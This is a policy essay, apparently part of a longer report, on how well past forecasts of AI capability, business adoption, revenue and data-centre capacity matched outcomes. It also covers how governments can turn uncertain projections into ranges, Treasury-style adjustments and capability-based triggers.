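Todd attributes his low forecasts partly to adding a fixed number of points to scores that may instead double at a steady rate. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years, but someone who adds two points every six months will predict 10%. The IEA made a similar mistake in its solar projections. Doubling can't continue as a score approaches 100%, so forecasters who relied on it for SWE-Bench Verified would have predicted scores that were too high. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the faster progress that began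 in 2024 would last, so Todd chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one.

Success on exam-like tests doesn't show that AI can do paid work, which most deployment forecasts depend on. The Remote Labor Index is more demanding, because it gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A forecast that the score would double over that time would have given 5%, about an eighth of the reported result. The index still measures only an agent's capability to finish projects somebody has already defined, so a higher score doesn't show that companies have reorganised their work to hand such projects over.

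### Businesses' forecasts of their own AI use

Every two weeks since September 2023, the Census Bureau has asked American businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. It draws on a sample of 1.2 million businesses and receives about 20,000 replies each time. Comparing expected use with reported use six months later gives a regular measure of a deployment forecast's accuracy, which almost no other young technology has had.

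In early 2024, 5.4% of firms were using AI, and firms' survey replies implied that about 6.6% would be using it by early autumn. Growth figures in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, imply that the share in September was about 5.7%. For later dates, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) report what firms expected. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the shares that actually used it.

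| When firms answered | Share expected to use AI within six months | Actual share about six months later | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 1.16 |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% | 1.0 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 21.1% | 1.04 |
| April 2026 | At most 23% | 24.6% | 0.93 or less |

The first forecast's ratio makes it look more accurate than it was. Firms as a group expected the share to grow by 1.2 points, and it grew by about 0.3, so a forecast of "no change" would have been more accurate. By 2026 their expectations were much more accurate than a "no change" forecast, which would have given a ratio of 0.85 in the third row and 0.80 in the fourth.

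*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found a similar sequence. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and lately close to expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, for example, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The two economists think firms may be learning how useful AI is to them, but say they need more years of data to confirm this.

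The Bureau of Economic Analysis summary *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that expected AI use was on average within 2 percentage points of actual use. But the share of firms using AI rose by only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about 2 points every six months, so a forecast of no change would also have come within about 2 points for much of the period.

Businesses anticipated a change in the trend, which is better evidence of foresight. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compared firms' expected and actual use of AI. He found that the share expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still following its earlier trend. Actual use sped up about six months later, at the start of 2025. Goldschlag points out that someone extending the past trend would have missed this change.

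Predicting their own AI use six months ahead is an easy test for businesses, because they know their plans and budgets. The industries that use AI most were less accurate. At the end of 2025, firms in finance and in professional services such as law and engineering still underestimated how much their use would grow by the following spring, TechInformed reports. These results don't show whether anyone can predict AI use five or ten years ahead, the horizon that matters for planning schools or power stations.

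The two questions also cover different lengths of time. A firm that uses AI once a quarter to prepare its accounts could truthfully say it will use AI in the next six months, then truthfully say six months later that it hasn't used any in the past two weeks. That should make expectations look slightly too high even if every firm predicts its own use correctly.

### What counts as using AI

The Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use in November 2025. It had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in any business function, which includes writing advertisements or sorting invoices. The reported share of businesses using AI rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. As with the FAA's two counts of drones, a change in what is counted can make an accurate forecast look inaccurate. A forecast of 10% that was exactly right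 under the old wording has an error ratio of 0.58 against the new count.

No single correction would work for every industry. Allen shows that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, where companies evidently used AI more in the office than on the production line.

In October 2026 the question changed again because of an executive order. The survey now asks whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was formerly called artificial intelligence (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new wording seems to have made little difference so far. The share of businesses reporting use was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to Kent Applied.

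Small movements in survey data can mislead forecasters even when the question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show large companies giving up AI, with use among firms of at least 250 employees falling from about 14% to 12%. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, it showed use among these firms rising under the new wording, from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

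Survey estimates of AI use differ widely, even for the same country in the same months. At the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI by the Census measure, 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI. A forecast that "40% will use AI by 2025" would have been more than twice the first figure, close to the second and about half the third.

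Allen thinks the gap between 18% and 78% is mainly due to whom each survey samples, but sampling can't explain most of it. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Weighting the Census answers by employment still raises the share only to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Even among the largest firms, 37% told the Census Bureau in spring 2026 that they used AI, so surveying only large firms would still give a figure well short of 78%. The wording of the questions and who answers them must matter a great deal. An executive may know of an AI project that the employee who fills in the Census form doesn't know about, or may feel some pressure to report one.

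AI has spread quickly when measured by the share of workers who use it. The share of Americans using generative AI at work rose by 9.7 percentage points in the year to November 2025. Goldschlag notes that the share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, or about 2 points a year. But much of the use of AI is light. Only 12% of workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 survey. Gallup, which asks about AI in general, found that daily use rose from 8% in mid-2025 to 16% in the third quarter of 2026, when 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year.

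### Revenue, jobs and output

AI companies have earned more than expected, which suggests that forecasters did not generally overestimate deployment. The table uses annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
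| *AI 2027*: OpenAI, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 0.90 |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | 0.58 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Below 0.9, unless revenue falls |

The first of these errors came partly from the survey itself, which listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion. Some of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the number supplied. Multiplying the correct figure by 3.4 gives $21.8 billion and a ratio of 0.72, so on a logarithmic scale the old number accounts for about half of the error. The rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected. Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double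 or triple.

AI companies' revenue nearly quintupled while the share of American firms using AI rose by about two-thirds. Part of the difference must come from consumers and other countries, but existing customers probably also bought much more. A forecaster who correctly predicted how many firms would adopt AI could therefore still be badly wrong about how much they would use it.

Forecasts of how much AI would be used at work were also too low. Todd reports that most of the expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The clearest overestimate concerned public opinion. The AI Digest's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the actual share of 0.6%.

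Most forecasters expected little effect on total employment or output by now, and they have been right. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the results of two Census Bureau surveys that asked firms how AI had affected their number of employees over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms said that AI had increased their employment, 2.6% said it had reduced it and the rest reported no change. Two years later, when far more firms used AI, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a reduction. The first survey's answers must contain some noise, because slightly more firms reported an effect on employment than were using AI at the time.

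Executives give a similar account of the recent past but expect AI to have more effect soon. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it on average to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

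These forecasts can be checked around the start of 2029. They are modest next to the rise in test scores, since 1.4% over three years is less than half a per cent a year. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37% in McKinsey's 2026 survey, which doesn't suggest that the effects have started to spread. Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well, but they can observe that use directly, whereas they have to guess how much of a change in profit or staffing AI caused. Highfill and Samuels also looked at firms that adopted AI in 2016–18 and found only unclear links between what those firms wanted from it and what later happened in their industries.

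### Data centres

Forecasts of the data centres and electricity that AI will need depend on both capability and deployment, and the current ones can't yet be scored. The IEA estimates that hyperscale data centres (those of at least 100 MW) had 36 GW of capacity worldwide in 2024. It projects 62 to 108 GW by the end of 2030, or growth of 9 to 20% a year. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave central forecasts within that range, with experts at 92 GW, superforecasters at 86 GW and the public at 83 GW.

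That agreement supports the IEA less than it seems to, because the Forecasting Research Institute took both its definition of a hyperscale data centre and its comparison with 2024 from the agency. The panel may therefore partly have been adjusting the IEA's own numbers. In the same survey, the experts underestimated programming scores. If they also underestimated how much companies would pay for AI, the pressure to build data centres would be greater than they assumed, though a shortage of grid connections could still keep the total down.

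Electricity use also depends on how heavily data centres use their capacity. Data centres with 92 GW of capacity would use about 800 TWh a year at full power, but about 480 TWh if they averaged 60% of it. A utility with an exactly correct capacity forecast could therefore still misjudge how much electricity to generate. Nuclear capacity forecasts similarly missed the extra output that owners got from existing reactors.

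## How much weight AI projections deserve in policy

A simple argument for distrusting AI projections is that official forecasts of earlier technologies often missed by large factors, and similar bodies now use similar methods to forecast AI.

The first premise holds better for distant dates than for near ones. Goodman and Krymm's forecast of world nuclear capacity was ten times too high after 25 years, but the American fibre industry's forecast of its own coverage was only 12% too low after six. The second premise is about half true. The IEA, whose solar scenarios were far too low, also uses scenarios to project data-centre capacity. But most forecasts of AI's abilities come from panels and tournaments, whose members give probabilities and whose organisers publish the scores. These practices make errors easier to find, but the errors have still not been small.

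Doubt about a forecast is a reason to widen the range on both sides of it. People who cite failed forecasts often mean only that AI will arrive later, or matter less, than projected. But expert panels have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, so a minister who halved every AI projection because nuclear power fell short of its forecasts would have made the capability forecasts less accurate.

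### Whether the record carries over to AI

Delays in building nuclear reactors may be a poor guide to the pace of AI adoption. Reactors took years to build, but AI is software, and a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer that access is only one of several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws slowly change to suit them. Each step has its own delay, and instant release removes only one of them. American factories gained little productivity from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange buildings around production lines and train workers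 differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had been using the doctor's diagnosis.

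*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that headline figures exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved using it. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

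Later adoption figures are harder to reconcile with a slow spread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Adoption times were already falling. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, telephones took about six decades to reach 70% of American households and electricity about four. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that they chose measures that make adoption look slow, and adds that a change can be slow and still unprecedented.

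Much of this dispute is about what to count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only about 15% used it every day. Light use has spread unusually fast. It is still unknown whether organisations will also reorganise faster than factory owners did, and the 40-year delay comes from a single technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast, that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025", doesn't help much because it has no numbers.

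Their argument is a good reason to discount projections that AI will transform a whole economy within a few years. It is less reassuring about harms that a few users could cause. A single gang with a capable model could attack a hospital's computers long before most hospitals have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI also helps defenders find weaknesses in their own software. But that requires defenders to adopt AI quickly, and the essay gives many reasons why organisations don't.

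AI developers, unlike outside forecasters, can see systems they haven't released. That should help them predict capabilities some months ahead, but it tells them less about what customers will do. Reactor makers in the 1960s could see their orders, but utilities later cancelled many of them. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that developers can't count on customers to adopt a good model without help. Developers also gain from high forecasts. A government would do better to ask them for their latest test results than for their predictions.

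The hardest objection to answer is that AI may speed up its own development, which earlier technologies such as reactors and solar panels could not do. If that happens, forecasts based on past trends in capability will be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the technology. Even with a better model, for example, a new drug still has to go through trials and regulatory review. They judged in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself in this way, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it does. Their point about outside limits is stronger than their judgement of how close self-improvement is, because AI's abilities have since exceeded most forecasts. For policymakers, the possibility of self-improvement justifies a higher upper end for capability forecasts more than a few years ahead, but it doesn't justify any particular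 date.

Finally, half a dozen past technologies are a small reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful reference class for the risks of AI. An insurer can price a car policy from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no comparable record or rules to use. Yet for adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on electricity, computers and the internet, another small class, which includes only technologies that succeeded.

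This reference class has too few cases to supply a correction factor for AI projections, but it can show how large forecast errors become and which obstacles forecasters tend to leave out. It is most relevant to the parts of AI that resemble the past cases, such as data centres, which need land, grid connections and permits, and robotaxis, which need regulators' approval. For test scores and programming ability, AI forecasts whose target dates have passed are better evidence than the history of nuclear power.

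### Questions to ask about a projection

A policymaker should first work out whether a projection concerns what AI will be able to do or how widely people will use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each step from capability to use. A language model is a capability, an AI code editor is a product, and people using one to make simple apps are early adopters. Benchmarks measure the capability, trials with working professionals show whether the product helps, and surveys count the adopters. Forecasters go wrong when they use one of these measures to predict another. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that score was little help in predicting how many law firms would use it, or for what.

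A projection's title may also suggest a broader capability than its definition requires. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so a system could meet the definition without being able to do anyone's job.

Counts of AI use need the same care. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, several times the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used it. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. A regulator worried about AI diagnosis needs to know how many doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, which was only about 12% in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

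It helps to know who paid for a projection. A company that sells AI gains from a high forecast of demand, and a campaigner who wants strict rules may gain from a high forecast of capability. An interested party can still be right, as the Uranium Institute's accurate nuclear forecast shows, but its interest is a reason to look for another forecast by someone with a different stake. It also helps to know which policies the forecaster assumed. A projection of data-centre capacity, for example, depends on planning rules, who gets connected to the grid first and limits on chip exports.

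When judging a projection, it is most useful to check what the same forecaster predicted five years ago about today. Kaack and colleagues recommend that energy agencies publish the typical size of their past errors, so that readers can see how far to trust the next edition. Many organisations that forecast AI have no five-year record, through no fault of their own. Their ranges therefore rest on judgement, and readers have to use an error record from elsewhere.

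### Turning one number into a range

Kaack and colleagues put a bell curve around energy projections and base its width on the errors in earlier projections. Meteorologists set the width of the cone around a hurricane's predicted path in the same way.

The method can be tried on data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow by 56 GW, from 36 GW in 2024 to 92 GW at the end of 2030. These experts have no track record on data centres, so the table uses five forecasts of other technologies, each made roughly four to seven years ahead.

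| Past forecast | Error ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear capacity in 1980, made in 1974 | 2.1 | +0.74 |
| US hobby drones in 2021, made in 2017 | 2.2 | +0.79 |
| US commercial drones in 2022, made in 2018 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| US homes that fibre would reach by 2025, made in 2019 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Take-up in the first phase of Britain's rural broadband programme | 0.35 | −1.05 |

The logarithms average almost exactly zero, so there is no case for moving the central forecast up or down. To get the typical size of the errors, square the logarithms, average the squares and take the square root. The result is 0.71, or a factor of two. On a bell curve, 80% of outcomes fall within 1.28 times the typical error, which here means within a factor of about 2.5. Applied to the expected increase, this gives:

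low end = 36 + 56 ÷ 2.5 = 58 GW

high end = 36 + 56 × 2.5 = 176 GW

The IEA's range for the same date is 62 to 108 GW. Its low end is close to the calculated one, but its high end is far below the calculated 176 GW. Reaching 176 GW would take growth of about 30% a year, compared with 20% in the IEA's highest case. If the centres ran at 60% of capacity on average, they would use about 300 TWh a year at the low end of the calculated range and 925 TWh at the high end.

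Five forecasts are a very small sample, so the range depends on which cases are chosen. Adding the IEA's 2018 projection of solar installations, which was about six times too low, would widen the range to roughly 52 to 238 GW. But researchers tend to study forecasts that went wrong, so the true range may be narrower. An analyst with a long data series on data-centre capacity could use another method that Kaack and colleagues tested and suggest for forecasts with short records. It bases the width of the range on how much capacity has changed over past periods of the same length as the forecast.

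Both methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones, and a bell curve can understate the chance of extreme outcomes. If AI began to speed up its own development, any range based on errors in drone and broadband forecasts would be too narrow.

### How the British Treasury corrects for optimism

The British government already requires officials to correct their forecasts for past errors. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, its manual for judging spending proposals, says that projects usually cost more, take longer and deliver smaller benefits than officials expect. Officials must therefore raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefits from the start. They should base the adjustment on their own organisation's average past errors, or on the Treasury's general figures if they have no such record.

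HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an unusual civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million. Officials first add the general adjustment of 66%, which brings the total to £166 million. They then spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have added £30 million. This reduces the adjustment to £36 million, so the project now costs £110 million plus £36 million held against remaining problems. Under this rule, officials can lower the adjustment by dealing with specific risks, but not simply by saying they are confident.

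An AI system would probably count as equipment and development, a category that includes new software. For this category, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives an adjustment of up to 200% for cost and 54% for time. A department that expects to pay £10 million for such a system should therefore start by assuming £30 million. The guidance calls these figures upper bounds, but they are the average overruns in a sample of past projects, so they don't show how large the worst overruns could be. They also come from a study published in 2002.

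The same study had too little data to estimate how far benefits usually fall short, and adoption forecasts matter most in estimating benefits. The Treasury's approach is to calculate a switching value, the point at which a project stops being worthwhile. In one of its hypothetical examples, a project has benefits of £3.54 million and costs of £2.96 million, so it fails if benefits are more than 16% below the forecast. Suppose the project were an AI assistant for civil servants, with benefits proportional to the number who use it. It would make a loss if the forecast of use had an error ratio above 1.2. Officials can therefore see that the project leaves little room for error without knowing exactly how many people will use the assistant.

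The Treasury always adjusts estimates in the same direction, but a similar correction made most of the EIA's forecasts less accurate. Raising cost estimates is still sensible because nearly every kind of large project goes over budget, but adoption forecasts have been both too high and too low. For AI capability, the Treasury's rule would adjust forecasts in the wrong direction, because they have mostly been too low.

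### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report recommends no particular policies.

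Critics of early action have a reasonable case. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that new AI safety laws would be premature and would solve the wrong problems. Rules written around today's products can also lock in categories that soon become outdated. For instance, a law might class all AI used in insurance as high-risk, although using it to read a scanned form is much less risky than using it to refuse a claim.

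How bad it is to be early depends on the price. Suppose a government can spend £20 million now on protecting hospitals from AI-assisted attacks, and expects this to prevent £400 million of damage if such attacks become common. Preparing is worthwhile if:

probability of the attacks > cost of preparing ÷ damage prevented = 20 ÷ 400 = 5%

If one forecaster says 20% and another says 60%, the government can ignore the disagreement, because both figures are well above the break-even probability of 5%. If preparing cost £300 million, the break-even probability would be 75%, and neither forecast would justify preparing.

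Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection is strong when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. In that case they favour measures that would be useful whichever view turns out to be right, such as hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report accidents and protecting whistleblowers. But some measures, such as licensing powerful models, can't satisfy both views. Licences would keep dangerous systems in fewer hands, but would also leave fewer companies competing and fewer outside researchers looking for flaws. A better projection of capability would help policymakers decide whether to require licences, but it wouldn't settle the question.

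Paying for better data is among the cheapest ways to reduce uncertainty about AI projections. The AI Incident Database, for example, draws on news reports, so it misses accidents that no journalist covered. Mandatory reporting would fill that gap. Officials at US federal agencies told Sylak-Glassman and colleagues that they wanted automatic alerts when an indicator passed a set level, partly because some technologies changed too fast for their analysts to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their leaderboard of AI agents into such a warning system.

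An alert is more useful if the government has already decided how to respond. According to a statement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, the International AI Safety Report highlights "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take a given step if tests show a given capability. A transport ministry could similarly commit to hiring more inspectors once robotaxis carry 1% of a city's trips. It would then not need to forecast the date, which is the part of driverless car forecasts that has most often been wrong.

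The obvious danger is that officials notice the threshold too late. They can allow for this by setting the trigger below the level that worries them:

trigger = worrying level ÷ 2^(time needed to respond ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government needs 18 months to respond to AI that can reliably complete 64-hour software tasks, and the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles every six months. That length would double three times during the response, so the government should start when AI reaches 8-hour tasks. If test results also reach officials six months late, it should start when the results show 4-hour tasks.

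The formula fails if progress speeds up. With a doubling time of four months, a trigger of 8 hours gives only 12 months' warning. Progress could easily speed up, since by early May METR's measure of task length had already reached most of the level that experts had forecast for December 2026. A lower trigger gives more warning but causes more false alarms, so the first trigger should set off only cheap steps, such as drafting rules and training staff, and later triggers should set off the expensive ones. Requiring developers to report test results before they release a model would also give earlier notice. No threshold protects against a sudden jump, so some defences are worth building before any threshold is reached.

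Policy triggers based on AI capabilities will often cause false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor describe capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for AI to have large effects, because a system that passes a test may still be too unreliable or expensive to use. The trigger for retraining workers should therefore be how much employers use AI, while the trigger for defending computer networks should be what AI can do.

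**Reversible choices.** HM Treasury recommends pilot studies, and for projects that are very uncertain or hard to undo, it recommends real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to change course. An electricity company that doesn't know how many data centres will come could buy land for four substations, build one, and add the others as customers sign contracts. Each substation would cost somewhat more than if the company built all four together, but it would avoid being left with three that nobody needs. The Treasury warns that the analysis usually requires a probability for each scenario, which can make a guess look precise.

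Contracts can also reduce what governments lose when forecasts are wrong. A government that subsidises data centres could require companies to return part of the money if demand exceeds their forecast, as Britain did for rural broadband.

Some decisions about AI can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that delays publication can still publish later. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless favour wide availability for now because it spreads power and helps defenders, though they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Laws are easier to reverse, especially if they expire unless legislators renew them. But expiry dates can be disruptive. American wind developers stopped building each time their tax credit lapsed.
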